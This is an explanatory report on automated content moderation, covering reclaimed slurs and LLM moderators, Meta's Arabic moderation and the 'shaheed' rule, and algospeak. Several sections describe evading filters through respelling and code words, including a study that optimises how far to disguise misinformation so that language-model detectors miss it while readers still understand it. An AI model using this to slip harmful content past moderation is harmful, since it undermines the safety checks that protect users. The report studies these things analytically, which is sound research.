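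Sentences with reclaimed slurs got the highest scores, but so did sentences with some other terms, including "throw shade", which means to insult someone subtly, and "drag family". Both terms come from drag slang, which has roots in Black and Latino communities. A filter trained to recognise reclaimed slurs would still make these mistakes, because neither term is a slur.

One annotator labelled most of the sentences alone. Volunteers from the community later checked about an eighth of the collection and agreed with her moderately well about harm. A bigger limitation is that Veloso and colleagues did not run the classifiers on comparable harmless slang from other groups. HateBERT might flag a large share of any informal writing, so without that comparison it is unclear how much of the 31% is specific to queer slang.

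### Moderation by written policy

Perspective's standard for toxicity is fixed in the trained model, so Jigsaw has to collect new labels and retrain to change it. In moderation by written policy, a company writes its rules in ordinary language and puts them in the prompt of a language model, which applies them to each post. If a rule works badly, the company can edit it. This approach is attractive for a filter that has to keep up with changing language, because editing a policy is far quicker than retraining a model.

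In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested the promise on the same 300 posts, comparing nine systems: four moderation models, a general-purpose language model related to each one, and Perspective. They asked the general-purpose models whether each slur was reclaimed or derogatory, in what context it appeared, and why. For most of the other systems, they counted a flag as "derogatory". They took the correct answer to be the annotators' majority judgment, assuming the post's author belonged to the group. By that standard, about 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses.

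Their main score is F1 for reclaimed uses. If P is the share of a system's "reclaimed" verdicts that are right, and R is the share of reclaimed posts that it recognises, then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The last column of the table gives the effect on F1 of adding definitions of reclaimed use to the prompt.

| System | Type | Effect of adding definitions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | General | Improved |
| Gemma 2 | General | Improved |
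| Llama 3.1 | General | Worsened |
| WildLlama | General | Worsened |
| Omni-Moderation (OpenAI) | Moderation | Improved |
| ShieldGemma | Moderation | Improved, from 0.45 to 0.64 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Moderation | Not tested |
| WildGuard | Moderation | Not tested |
| Perspective | Moderation | Not tested |

The audit examines the policies, the decisions, the reasoning behind them, the disparities between slurs, and the effect of steering the models with definitions.

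As written, some of the policies allow reclaimed uses. Llama Guard 3's hate category covers content that "demeans or dehumanizes people" because of characteristics such as race, and a friendly use of a slur between members of the group does neither. The model still flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and the f-word at high rates, and it almost always gave hate as the category. ShieldGemma's policy is less clear because it prohibits racial slurs but permits positive references to a protected group, and a proud use of a slur falls under both clauses. WildGuard's documentation doesn't define its hate category, and the model's output doesn't show which category led to a flag.

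The decisions were poor throughout. Chance and Chang used Cohen's kappa to measure each system's agreement with the annotators' majority, where 0 again means chance-level agreement. Over all three slurs, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. A system that answered "reclaimed" every time would have been right about 59% of the time, and only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation beat that, both with the definitions in the prompt. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one, so on these posts it was in effect a slur detector. Its developers built it mainly for requests to chatbots, which may explain the result, but a platform that adopted it for posts would still risk flagging users for reclaimed slurs.

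Models built for moderation were not consistently better or worse than general-purpose ones. ShieldGemma did better than Gemma 2, a related general-purpose model, but WildGuard did worse than WildLlama. Whether a post containing a reclaimed slur stays up may therefore depend on whose model a platform uses.

Systems did best on the b-word and worst on the n-word, where only Llama 3.1 had a positive kappa (0.04). Chance and Chang suggest that the b-word is easiest because its reclaimed use is common in mainstream culture, and that the systems serve Black users worst. They may be right, but the human labels are also weakest for the n-word. When annotators judged whether a use was reclaimed at all, alpha for that word was −0.025. If six people agree no better than chance, their majority view is close to random, and even an excellent model could not match it reliably. Perspective's minimum score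 of 0.40 for posts with the n-word is better evidence of unequal treatment, since it does not depend on the labels.

The models gave nearly interchangeable explanations, even when their verdicts differed. They used a wider range of words to describe the effects of slurs on people than to describe how communities use slurs. They mentioned LGBTQ people without prompting when explaining a reclaimed f-word, but rarely mentioned Black people when explaining the n-word until the prompt included group membership. Chance and Chang also report written explanations from Omni-Moderation, although OpenAI's documentation lists only scores and flags as that filter's output. It is unclear what produced the text, so those results deserve less weight.

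### What editing the policy achieved

Most models received the definitions in a second prompt, which described reclaimed use as an expression of pride, camaraderie or shared identity and derogatory use as disparaging. F1 rose by 0.11 to 0.27 for the four systems that improved. Llama 3.1 and WildLlama changed their classifications about as often as the other models, but more of their changes were wrong than right.

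The models also started to repeat the definitions in their explanations, whichever verdict they gave. "Reclamatory", a word from the new prompt, became the most characteristic term in explanations of why a use of the n-word was derogatory. Chance and Chang conclude that the definitions changed how models justified their decisions more than how they made them.

Results were mixed on a harder task, in which the models had to choose which of eight contexts a slur appeared in, such as a quotation, sarcasm or a reply to abuse. Giving the models definitions of the contexts raised Gemma 2's accuracy from 25% to 41% overall, but lowered it from 41% to 23% on the b-word. WildLlama's accuracy dropped from 28% to 5%, below the 12.5% expected from random guessing, because it began to use only three of the contexts.

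ShieldGemma provides the cleanest test of policy editing because, for this model, Chance and Chang kept the existing hate policy and added only a statement that reclaimed language does not violate it. The model's average estimate of the probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, it fell by 0.15 and 0.13, so the model barely improved at telling the two uses apart. For the b-word, it fell less for reclaimed posts (0.02) than for derogatory ones (0.05), the opposite of the intended effect.

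A developer could have achieved much the same result by raising the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.6. The rise in F1 from 0.45 to 0.64 looks large because most of the posts were reclaimed uses and the unedited model flagged too many of them, so flagging fewer posts across the board improved the score. A system that labeled every post as reclaimed would have a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.74.

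Some of the general models' improvement may come from information about the speaker. The second prompt told them to assume that the author belonged to the community, as the annotators had, and the first prompt did not. That would fit the idea that the models lack information about the speaker, but a platform could not use the same instruction on live posts because it would excuse outsiders as well.

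In this test, editing the policy made ShieldGemma more lenient but did not enable it to distinguish the two uses, so it was not a substitute for retraining. The evidence is limited to 300 posts, one set of definitions, and language models from 2024 or earlier. Chance and Chang did not try adding worked examples to the prompt, and newer models may apply the same definitions better. An edit should work better for a rule that depends only on what a post contains, such as a ban on advertising a particular product.

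### Training on reclaimed uses

If definitions are not enough, a developer can train a classifier on labelled examples of reclaimed use. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 19 teams attempted this on the same data. The organisers collected 4,983 posts containing LGBTQ-related terms in Italian, Spanish and English. Five native speakers judged each post, and the organisers tried to balance the annotators by gender and by whether they were LGBTQ. Teams trained their classifiers on 60% of the posts and used them to classify the rest.

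The organisers ranked the entries by macro F1, the average of the F1 for reclaimed posts and the F1 for the others.

| | Italian | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,811 | 1,461 | 1,711 |
| Reclaimed | 19% | 15% | 9% |
| Annotators' agreement (alpha) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Best score, post only | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Best score, post and author's biography | 0.90 | 0.74 | not offered |

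Scores are higher where annotators agree more, which makes sense, since a classifier can't learn a distinction that its labels don't draw consistently. The languages with higher scores also had more training examples of reclaimed slurs.

The Italian score of 0.90 may overstate how well training works, because the data made the task easier than real moderation. Many of the terms were ordinary identity words such as "trans", which appeared 456 times in the Italian test posts, and 451 of those uses counted as not reclaimed. One respelling of an Italian slur, with two letters swapped, occurred only in reclaimed posts. A classifier could therefore do well by learning which words tend to be reclaimed, without learning to tell reclaimed uses of a word from other uses. The organisers had also searched for words such as "pride" and "rainbow" to find reclaimed uses, and Ferrando and colleagues warn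 that models may have relied on such cues. Angry posts that use a reclaimed slur without these cues would be a harder test.

Small classifiers performed competitively with large language models. An entry that relied on a large language model won only one of the five rankings, which was for English. The team gave Claude 4.5 Haiku a database of reclaimed terms and scored 0.64, compared with 0.58 for the organisers' baseline.

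More than half of the entries tested both with and without the authors' biographies did worse with them, and the largest gain was 0.03, although the biographies should have helped if a slur's meaning depends on the speaker. Several teams blamed the biographies, which often contained only something like "Music lover" or "Madrid".

Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, used a language model to infer from each tweet and its author's biography whether the author was affiliated with the LGBTQ community. They then trained a second model on these inferred labels and combined it with a reclamation classifier. The extra model brought no measurable benefit. On their development data, the combination scored 0.88 in Italian and 0.64 in Spanish, compared with 0.90 and 0.67 for a simpler classifier, and neither difference was statistically significant.

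Better guesses about authors might help more, but they would also be more intrusive. A platform that used this method on everyone would be estimating its users' sexual orientation, usually without asking them. Tedeschini and Fasulo acknowledge that the method risks violating privacy and stereotyping people, and they used the guesses only in training. Chance and colleagues reject the approach because it would support surveillance. Harassers could also easily abuse it by adding a rainbow flag to their biographies.

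### What a correct label can mean

All of these scores depend on treating the majority view as correct, and the majority view depends on the question annotators are asked. When Chance and colleagues told annotators to make no assumption about the author, 58.5% of the answers described the slur as derogatory. When the annotators assumed the author belonged to the group, the majority judged the slur to be reclaimed in about 59% of the same posts. Both figures can be accurate, partly because members of a group can also use a reclaimed word to insult each other. But a filter trained on the first set of answers would be much stricter than one trained on the second.

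A label for a reclaimed slur should at least record what the annotators assumed about the speaker. If they disagree because they lack information, showing them the whole conversation would help. If they have read it and still disagree about whether the word is acceptable, more evidence won't produce a single right answer. A majority vote would hide that disagreement, so developers can instead record the share of annotators who objected and train the classifier to predict it.

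Suppose that two of six annotators would report the post. A classifier could correctly predict that one in three would object, but the platform must still decide what to do with the post. Removing it sides with the two who feel harmed by the word over the four who see nothing wrong with it, and leaving it up does the opposite.

Instead of making one decision for everyone, a platform can let users choose what they see, for example with a setting for each type of language. But a setting that hides the n-word would hide both a racist's posts and a Black user's jokes, and Chance and colleagues cite a user study in which a participant objected to such a setting for this reason. This approach also leaves the people the word targets to manage the abuse themselves.

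Chance and Chang propose automating decisions only in categories where the speaker's identity doesn't matter, sending the rest to human reviewers, and giving the communities a part in writing the policy. Human review will help only if the reviewers see more than the annotators did, such as the earlier messages and the reply from the person addressed. It is also unclear who would speak for a community, since the trans interviewee and the gay men who have reclaimed the f-word would presumably write different rules for it.

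## Palestinian Arabic on Facebook and Instagram

A platform can have human reviewers check posts that a filter might misclassify, but this helps only if the reviewers understand the language. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran into this problem in May 2021, during fighting between Israel and Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza. Civil society groups complained to the company about restrictions on Palestinian speech and a rise in antisemitic posts. The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation independently, later recommended an outside inquiry into whether Meta moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias, and Meta commissioned the consultancy BSR to carry it out.

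### Errors in Arabic and Hebrew

BSR's *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021* (2022) drew on Meta's internal data, individual cases, and interviews with staff and users. It found over-enforcement (wrongful removals and penalties) and under-enforcement (failure to act on posts that broke the rules) in both Arabic and Hebrew. Arabic had more over-enforcement per user, while Hebrew had more under-enforcement.

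Part of the difference came from Meta's tools and staffing. The company had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking moderators in the weeks before the fighting. Its systems detected possible violations before any user reported them at a much higher rate in Arabic than in Hebrew. Meta also bans praise of organisations that the United States lists as terrorist, including Hamas, so Palestinians discussing their own government were more likely to break its rules.

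One of the worst errors came from a block list entry and involved neither a classifier nor a dialect. A worker at an outsourcing firm was copying terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group, and added #AlAqsa to the block list. Meta then hid the hashtag from search results while people were using it to discuss events at the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam.

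BSR found no sign that Meta meant to favour either side and called the bias unintentional. It published no error rates, because it judged Meta's data too poor for detailed disclosure. Nobody knew how much of the content in each language broke the rules. The higher detection rate in Arabic is therefore weak evidence of bias by itself, and weaker than the wrongful removals, since even a perfect classifier would flag more Arabic posts if more of them broke the rules.

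### Dialect in the classifier and the review queue

Arabic dialects differ in vocabulary and grammar, and a moderator from Morocco may misread a post from Gaza. BSR thought Meta had probably sent some posts to reviewers who did not know the dialect. It also thought Meta's Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate on Palestinian Arabic, partly because the dialect is less common and partly because the classifiers had learned from reviewers' decisions. Hebrew reviewers had an easier task, since the language is more standardised and most of its speakers live in one country.

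If BSR is right, the classifiers were trained on labels that reflected reviewers' misunderstandings. A test labeled by the same reviewers would then miss the classifiers' errors, as with the African American English tweets. However, BSR only suggested that Meta investigate dialect as a possible cause, and did not test the classifiers on each dialect separately.

BSR recommended sending posts to reviewers by dialect or region, and asked Meta to consider a dialect-specific classifier. A year later, Meta (2023) said that a review of two years of data had persuaded it that routing by dialect would make decisions on the most serious Arabic content more precise. It had also studied a dialect-specific classifier, and chose to add software that recognises a post's dialect. Meta (2024) reported that it had improved the routing of Arabic posts after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, but the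 dialect system was still unfinished. According to Meta (2025), the system launched in November 2024, more than two years after BSR's review. It detects a post's dialect and gives priority to the moderators most likely to understand it.

Like setting separate thresholds for each dialect, routing posts to reviewers by dialect depends on a detector that will sometimes be wrong, but routing errors should do less harm. A misrouted post goes to a less suitable reviewer, which could also have happened without routing, and a writer who imitates another dialect does not get a more lenient threshold. Routing does not help with posts that a classifier removes without human review.

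### The rule on "shaheed"

Even a reviewer who understood a post perfectly might have had to remove it because of Meta's rule on the Arabic word "shaheed". English speakers usually translate the word as "martyr", but no English word has the same range of meanings. The Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as "Shaheed"* (2024) sets out these meanings. The word can refer to bearing witness, and it is also a first name and a surname. People use it for those who die for their country or a cause, while performing a religious duty, or as victims of an attack or a natural disaster. New Zealand's government used the plural for the victims of the Christchurch shooting. Some people also use it to glorify those who died committing terrorist attacks.

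Meta keeps a confidential list of dangerous organisations and individuals, which draws partly on US government lists. Meta treated "shaheed" as praise whenever it referred to someone on the list and removed the post, but people could use the word for anyone else. Meta normally lets users report on, neutrally discuss or condemn listed people, but it did not apply these exceptions to "shaheed". Violations brought severe strikes, which lead to account suspension sooner than ordinary ones.

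When Meta (2023) asked the Board for advice in February 2023, it estimated that the word caused more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. The estimate came from Meta's policy experts and reviewers, not from a count. A two-month analysis of reviewed content did show that the word accounted for the largest single category of removals under the dangerous organisations policy.

The Board gave examples of posts that Meta would remove. In one, a resident complains about the state of a road named after a listed person, and the road's name includes "shaheed". In another, a human rights defender describes and condemns a government's execution of a listed person. A classifier that applied the rule perfectly would remove both posts, so Meta could keep them up only by changing the rule, not by improving the training data or using a reviewer from the right region.

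The rule may also have caused ordinary errors. The Board thought the rule discouraged reviewers from looking at context and led them to also remove posts about people who were not on the list. For example, a relative might call someone killed in a terrorist attack "shaheed" and name the attackers to condemn them. The post would break no rule, but it would contain both the word and a listed name.

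### The arguments for and against the ban

The Board concluded that the ban was disproportionate. It argued that Meta could remove glorification of terrorists and incitement to violence under its other rules, so the ban's main added effect was to remove speech that those rules would allow. The ban mainly harmed Arabic speakers and Muslims who speak other languages that have borrowed the word. It gave journalists reason to avoid covering listed groups, and people living under such a group's control might need to write about it respectfully for their own safety.

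The Board delayed its opinion after the October 2023 attack and commissioned a check of how people were using the word. Of more than 12,000 public posts, only two supported Hamas, and nearly all described Palestinian casualties in Gaza. The check could not include posts that Meta had already removed, which were the most likely to have praised listed people. The word was usually harmless in the posts that stayed up, but very few of those mentioned a listed person, and the ban applied only to posts that did.

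Several groups that campaign against antisemitism told the Board that Meta's platforms could help terrorists spread propaganda and recruit. A minority of the Board's members shared the concern. Some wanted to keep the ban because terrorist organisations use the word to glorify killers, which can encourage others to imitate them. Others pointed out that nobody had measured the violence linked to the word or the number of harmless posts removed, and preferred to err on the side of safety.

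Meta acknowledged that it had no concrete data connecting such speech to violence. It cited three court cases, in Denmark, Israel and the United States, in which the word "shaheed" was part of the evidence. But the Danish and American defendants had written about wanting to die as a "shaheed" themselves. The ban covered references to listed people, so it would not obviously have caught those messages. The cases do show that the word can be evidence of intent when someone uses it about their own plans.

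### From one word to signals in the whole post

The Board recommended that Meta stop removing posts just for calling a listed person "shaheed", and remove them only if they broke another rule or contained a signal of violence. Meta had proposed six such signals, taken from its guidance on incitement, and the Board narrowed them to three.

| Signal proposed by Meta | The Board's recommendation |
|---|---|
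| Picture of a weapon | Keep |
| Stated intent to use or carry a weapon, or a call to do so | Keep |
| Reference to real-world violence | Limit to events on Meta's list, such as terrorist attacks |
| Military language | Drop as too broad |
| Reference to arson, looting or destruction of property | Drop as too broad |
| Threats, calls for or support for violence against people | Drop, because another policy already covers it |

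The signals are only clues, because news outlets often illustrate a militant's death with a picture of him holding a gun. The Board therefore also wanted the exceptions for reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation to apply when a signal is present. Meta worried that reviewers would struggle to apply these exceptions consistently across so many posts. In *PAO on the treatment of the term "shaheed"*, Meta (2024) described testing the narrower list on real posts from the markets where the word is common. It published no figures from the test, but concluded that the three signals caught the most potentially harmful content without restricting too much speech, and accepted the recommendation in full.

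The new rule changed the correct label for many posts, even though people were still using the word in the same way. For a classifier, this is still concept drift. Past removals would be misleading training examples unless someone relabelled them under the new rule.

### Altered spellings and symbols

Some people writing about the conflict changed the spelling of words they expected Meta to penalise, or used symbols instead. Neither BSR nor the Board measured how common this was. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) describes similar algospeak on TikTok, where users may also disguise words so that only certain people understand them.

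Palestinian users had reasons for such fears, including the hidden hashtag. They also had to guess whether Meta had limited their posts, because it did not notify people when it reduced a post's visibility. BSR identified possible reasons besides wording for posts reaching fewer people, including two Instagram faults and a temporary limit on all repeatedly reshared posts. A user who blamed a particular word might therefore have disguised it unnecessarily.

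A classifier trained on the ordinary spelling of a word may not recognise a disguised version, and dialect-identification software probably has more trouble with it too. If the classifier is then trained on examples of evasion, it may learn to treat the disguise itself as a sign of harm. That would penalise both a mourner who changed a letter in "shaheed" because she feared losing her account and a Hamas supporter who made the same change to get praise for an attack past the filter.

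### What had been measured by 2026

In its final update, Meta counted 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations as fully implemented. It had launched a Hebrew classifier for hostile speech and tightened control of its block lists. It had also replaced its ban on "praise" with a narrower one on "glorification" and reduced some penalties. Citing other priorities, it dropped plans to give users more specific reasons for strikes and to track hate speech by targeted group. Meta wrote that it expected dialect routing to reduce errors, but it gave no error rates from before or after the launch.

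The main published measurement is of posts containing "shaheed". The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* (2025) reported that the daily number of these posts with more than 50,000 views rose by 19.5% after the rule changed. The Board's data team compared March to August 2024 with October 2024 to April 2025, using 31,498 posts. The rise is consistent with fewer removals, but it does not show how many of the extra posts Meta would previously have removed. The count covers every use of the word, not only references to listed people, and the number of deaths people were writing about also changed during the war. The count would also rise if users who had disguised the word went back to spelling it normally, even if what they said had not changed.

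Meta also changed its enforcement more widely during the second period. In January 2025 it moved away from searching for hateful content itself and began to rely more on user reports, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*. Some posts with "shaheed" may have stayed up for that reason.

For the independent study *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), Arab annotators judged posts that Facebook had deleted, and most found that the posts did not break its standards. They mostly agreed that hate speech should be removed, but disagreed about other topics, especially pro-Palestinian posts. One deleted post asked God to have mercy on Sheikh Ahmed Yassin, the founder of Hamas, so some deletions may have followed Meta's rules even where annotators objected. A study of deleted posts cannot give the false positive rate, which also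 depends on how many harmless posts stayed up.

Complaints have continued. In *Israel and Palestine* (2024), the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 objects that Meta still removed too much Palestinian content while inflammatory Hebrew posts spread. In *Power & Pushback*, Arria (2026) describes a report on 3,520 cases of alleged suppression on Meta's platforms. Those cases may well include many real errors, as the complaints about #AlAqsa did. But they cannot show how often Meta suppressed such posts, because nobody knows how many comparable posts it left alone. They also cannot show whether dialect routing helped.

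Meta could settle much of this by publishing its classifiers' error rates for each language and dialect. The Board asked for results that outsiders could compare across languages or regions, partly because a system that performs well on average can perform badly on a single word. Meta replied that it had begun measuring accuracy for separate types of violation within the policy, but would not publish results by language or region.

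Dialect routing may also matter less in future. APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* (2026) cites reports that Meta plans to replace 90% of its content moderation with AI. If that happens, far fewer posts will reach a reviewer who knows the dialect, and Meta will have fewer of those reviewers' decisions to use in correcting its classifiers.

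## "Unalive" and other words used to avoid filters

On TikTok, many people write "unalive" instead of "kill", "dead" or "suicide" because they expect the plain words to get a video removed or shown to fewer people. Palestinian users altered their spelling for much the same reason. "Unalive" is probably the best-known example of algospeak. People use it to talk about bereavement, mental health and the news, all of which platforms allow, so most uses are benign avoidance.

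### From a meme to everyday speech

The linguist Adam Aleksic, who wrote a book about algospeak, traced the history of "unalive" on the Illinois radio programme The 21st Show. It started in a 2013 Spider-Man meme, which a 2018 meme about the game Roblox reused. TikTok users who discussed mental health then began using it seriously because they needed a way to tell their stories and share resources. By April 2022 it was common enough for the journalist Taylor Lorenz to use it as an example of algospeak in the Washington Post, in a passage that Language Log's *Algospeak* reproduces.

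"Unalive" has since spread to places with no filter. In *We are going to kill “unalive”*, the technology writer Anil Dash reports hearing people say "he unalived himself" aloud (Dash, 2026). The New Inquiry's *Tiktok LLM* describes a student who wrote "un-alive" in an email to a teacher. The essay argues that such words are often no longer algospeak, because people now choose them to soften a painful subject, as earlier generations did with "passed away".

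"Unalive" has changed rows twice in the grid from the first section. It was organic drift when it began as a joke, became avoidance on TikTok, and is organic drift again in the student's email. The date a word first appeared can be evidence of what caused it, but here that date would mislead because "unalive" is older than TikTok. A safety team that counted every "unalive" as an attempt to get past its filter would also count people who use it as an ordinary word.

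### Whether platforms punish plain words

The platforms deny that they punish particular words. According to The Star's *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025), a YouTube spokesperson told the BBC that the company has no list of banned or restricted words, and Meta and TikTok gave similar answers. *Say what?* (Grierson, 2026), an opinion piece in a Canadian student newspaper, cites a TikTok page according to which the algorithm flags explicit references to mature themes only for users who have turned on "restricted mode".

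A company could truthfully deny having a word list and still penalise posts for using plain words such as "suicide", because a classifier trained on labelled posts may learn to give high scores to posts that contain them. Perspective similarly scored every test post containing the n-word at 0.40 or higher.

In the summer of 2022, researchers interviewed 19 TikTok creators who used algospeak. One, who made educational videos about sexual assault, said TikTok had removed a video for bullying or harassment because its text included the word "harassment", but had left up videos that disguised the word. Many of the others had learned what to avoid by trial and error, and some had copied other creators. But one creator who discussed abortion rights openly was surprised that others thought they needed to disguise the word "abortion".

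News organisations report similar trouble. Erika Marzano of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle says in *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media* that TikTok sometimes flags its videos on drug policy or extremism "almost immediately". Her team now disguises some words with numbers and symbols such as asterisks. This avoidance is benign because the newsroom's job is to report on these subjects.

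These accounts are good evidence that TikTok removes some videos it should allow, but weaker evidence that a particular word was responsible, because creators often can't tell which part of a video caused the problem. TikTok removed several of one creator's videos about Jeffrey Epstein in a single day without identifying the offending sentence, although Instagram and YouTube left the same videos up. If most videos stay up anyway, a creator who disguises a word after a removal will probably see the next video stay up, whether or not the disguise helped. The interviewers also recruited people because they used algospeak, so creators who had used plain words without trouble were less likely to take part.

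Low view counts are even harder to interpret than removals. Grierson suggests that captions with emojis or unexpected wording may be more interesting, so viewers respond to them more and the algorithm shows them to more people. In that case, creators whose plain-worded videos did worse would be wrong to blame suppression. Aleksic told The 21st Show that TikTok suppresses videos that say "kill", but by Grierson's account, his book argues that it is hard to tell whether algospeak works or whether the censorship exists. Outsiders cannot easily check because companies make these decisions internally, as the University of Illinois' *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (2024) points out.

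A fair test would use many similar accounts to post the same videos, with plain or altered captions assigned at random, and compare removals and views. Dash proposes a rougher test, in which people publish in plain language, see where platforms restrict them, and complain publicly when that happens. He expects some to find that they were anticipating limits that "weren't even there". He is probably right that more people should try, because a false belief about the limits can last indefinitely if nobody tests them. But the risk is greater for a creator with strikes on an account, who could lose an income, than for Dash, who has his own website and can lose a post without much harm.

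Dash's argument about people's own filters does not depend on what platforms do. Someone who has lost a relative to suicide may use a tool that hides posts containing the word, but posts that say "unalive" will get past it. He does not object to content warnings or to well-known abbreviations such as "SA" for sexual assault, and he accepts that some people want a gentler word for a painful subject. Grierson adds that euphemisms increase the stigma around suicide and assault by implying they are shameful. That is plausible, but the column cites no study that measured this effect for algospeak.

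### Altered captions and plain audio

Interviews cannot show how common it is to alter words to avoid filters. *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation* (Zhao, 2026) measured this in 200,913 Chinese film-summary videos from 96 YouTube channels. At least 73 of the channels also post on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, where they tend to have much larger audiences. The narrator says each word normally, but the caption may replace some of its Chinese characters with Latin letters. Viewers can hear the original word, so the alteration can only be meant for software that reads the text.

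Zhao extracted the captions with image-recognition software, used GPT-4o to suggest which terms had been altered, and checked the suggestions by hand. This produced a dictionary of 2,067 altered terms. Zhao counted only replacements with Latin letters, so the figures understate the total.

About 80% of the channels had altered at least one word, but only 15% of the videos contained an alteration. Even words for killing, the most frequently altered group, were altered only 5.5% of the time. The videos with unaltered words were still on YouTube when Zhao collected them, so YouTube probably does not ban the words themselves. It may still impose a milder penalty, and the sample could not include videos that YouTube had already removed. Douyin may also be stricter than YouTube.

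Some creators applied a real rule far beyond its scope. China's advertising law prohibits absolute claims such as "the best" or "the first". The captions contained 10,082 altered superlatives and similar words, some of them in narration that advertised nothing, such as a mention of the first victim in a murder film. A Douyin vice president has said that the restriction applies only to online selling and that many of the circulating lists of "sensitive words" are rumours, but creators went on altering the words.

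Zhao found that creators altered words less often in videos that contained their own paid advertisements. The rate was 1.3 percentage points lower, after adjusting for caption length and audience size. Zhao had expected the opposite, since creators had more to lose in these videos, and could not explain the result. Superlatives were one of the few groups of words that creators altered more often, at 3.0% in videos with advertisements compared with 2.2% in other videos from the same channels on the same days. Creators may therefore take more care with superlatives where the law actually applies. But the rate for words about blood also rose, from 2.9% to 3.4%, which a ban on absolute claims would not explain. Only 498 videos contained such advertisements.

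Zhao also tested two commercial tools that creators use to check their scripts for risky terms. In a 5% sample of captions with the original words restored, the tools between them flagged only 61 of the 171 words that creators had altered. They also produced about 4,000 flags for words that creators had left unchanged. Creators and tool makers evidently disagree about which words are forbidden.

Zhao concludes that users' beliefs about moderation shape algospeak more than moderation itself does. The results fit that conclusion but do not establish it, because Zhao observed no moderation decisions. Creators who had correctly worked out which words Douyin penalised, and avoided every penalty by altering them, could have written much the same captions.

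### Comparison with adversarial drift

Sethi and Kantardzic's three characteristics of adversarial drift fit these cases poorly. In adversarial drift, only malicious messages change, but here harmless messages changed too, including those from mental-health communities, newsrooms and film narrators.

Another mark of deliberate evasion is that the change depends on the deployed classifier. This is partly true of algospeak. People would have had little reason to adopt "unalive" on TikTok without automated moderation, and some creators experimented to see what the platform would accept. But many people have never tested the filter and are reacting to its reputation, and the student's email was not a reaction to any filter.

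The remaining mark is that the change is meant to defeat the classifier and matters only if the classifier's performance drops. Creators do want to get past the filter. But if a filter would wrongly remove a mourner's post containing "suicide", and she writes "unalive" so that the post stays up, she has corrected a false positive. Performance drops when someone uses the same word to urge another person towards self-harm and the filter misses it. That message may have all three marks of an attack except that harmless users changed their wording first, which makes the message harder to pick out.

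### Eating-disorder hashtags on Instagram

In an older case, harmless and harmful purposes were harder to separate. Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016) describes a study by Stevie Chancellor and colleagues of Instagram's restrictions on hashtags used in communities that promote eating disorders. Users got round the restrictions by respelling the tags. Posts under the respelled tags discussed self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts by the larger community of people with eating disorders.

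The comparison does not quite support the headline of Georgia Tech's article, which says that banning words makes the problem worse. The people who were most unwell may also have been the most determined to follow the tags into new spellings. If so, the restrictions separated them from the others without making anyone more ill. Even so, a filter that recognised only the original spellings would have missed the people most in need of help.

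Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) followed up with a study of more than two million Instagram posts, *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, and found that respellings became more frequent over time. They point out that communities also use distinctive spelling to build solidarity and set themselves apart from outsiders. A spelling that people adopted to avoid a restriction may therefore survive as a sign of membership even after the restriction ends.

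The grid's question of whether the purpose is harmful has no simple answer here, because a single post can encourage others to starve themselves and also ask for company from people who are ill. The Georgia Tech team suggested leaving the tags searchable but first showing users a page with links to organisations that can help. Instagram could also suggest recovery-related terms in the search box. Neither measure requires the company to decide what each writer intended.

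### Being understood and being detected

Someone who disguises a message wants people to understand it and software to miss it. A heavier disguise makes both less likely to work out what the message means. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, tried to measure this trade-off. They model the share of readers who still understand a message after d changes with a logistic curve, which falls in an S-shape from nearly 1 towards 0:

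U(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(α(d − β)))

The midpoint, β, is the number of changes at which half of the readers understand the message, and α sets how steeply the curve falls. A second curve of the same kind, D(d), gives the share of messages that a filter detects. The disguise works best at the value of d that maximises U(d) × (1 − D(d)), the chance that a reader understands the message and the filter misses it.

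Fillies and colleagues wrote 20 false statements about COVID-19, each 10 to 15 words long. They applied seven broad kinds of disguise to each statement at five levels, altering from about 10% to 50% of the words, which produced 700 sentences. Seven language models then had to decide whether a sentence contained misinformation (detection) and work out the original form of each altered word (recovery).

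For GPT-4o-mini with code words, the detection curve had its midpoint at 2.71 changed words, so the model missed half of the statements once nearly three words had been replaced. The recovery curve had its midpoint at 0.85, so a single code word was usually enough to stop the model from restoring the original. Recovery also fell more steeply, with an α of 5.5 compared with about 1.5 for detection. At two changed words, the fitted curves put detection at about 74% and recovery below 1%.

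Taken literally, these curves mean that readers would stop understanding a writer's code words well before the filter stopped detecting them. The exact gap is uncertain, since the paper's appendix gives the detection midpoint as 3.70 instead of 2.71. But for code words, the recovery midpoint was lower than the detection midpoint in all seven models.

However, the two curves use different standards of success. The model passed the detection task if it gave the right verdict on the whole sentence, but it passed the recovery task only if the words it restored were at least 95% similar to the originals. People can often follow a sentence without naming every missing word, and the model flagged many sentences that it could not restore. It would be fairer to ask readers what the sentence claims. They would probably understand more heavily altered sentences than the recovery curve suggests, which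 would leave the writer more room to evade the filter.

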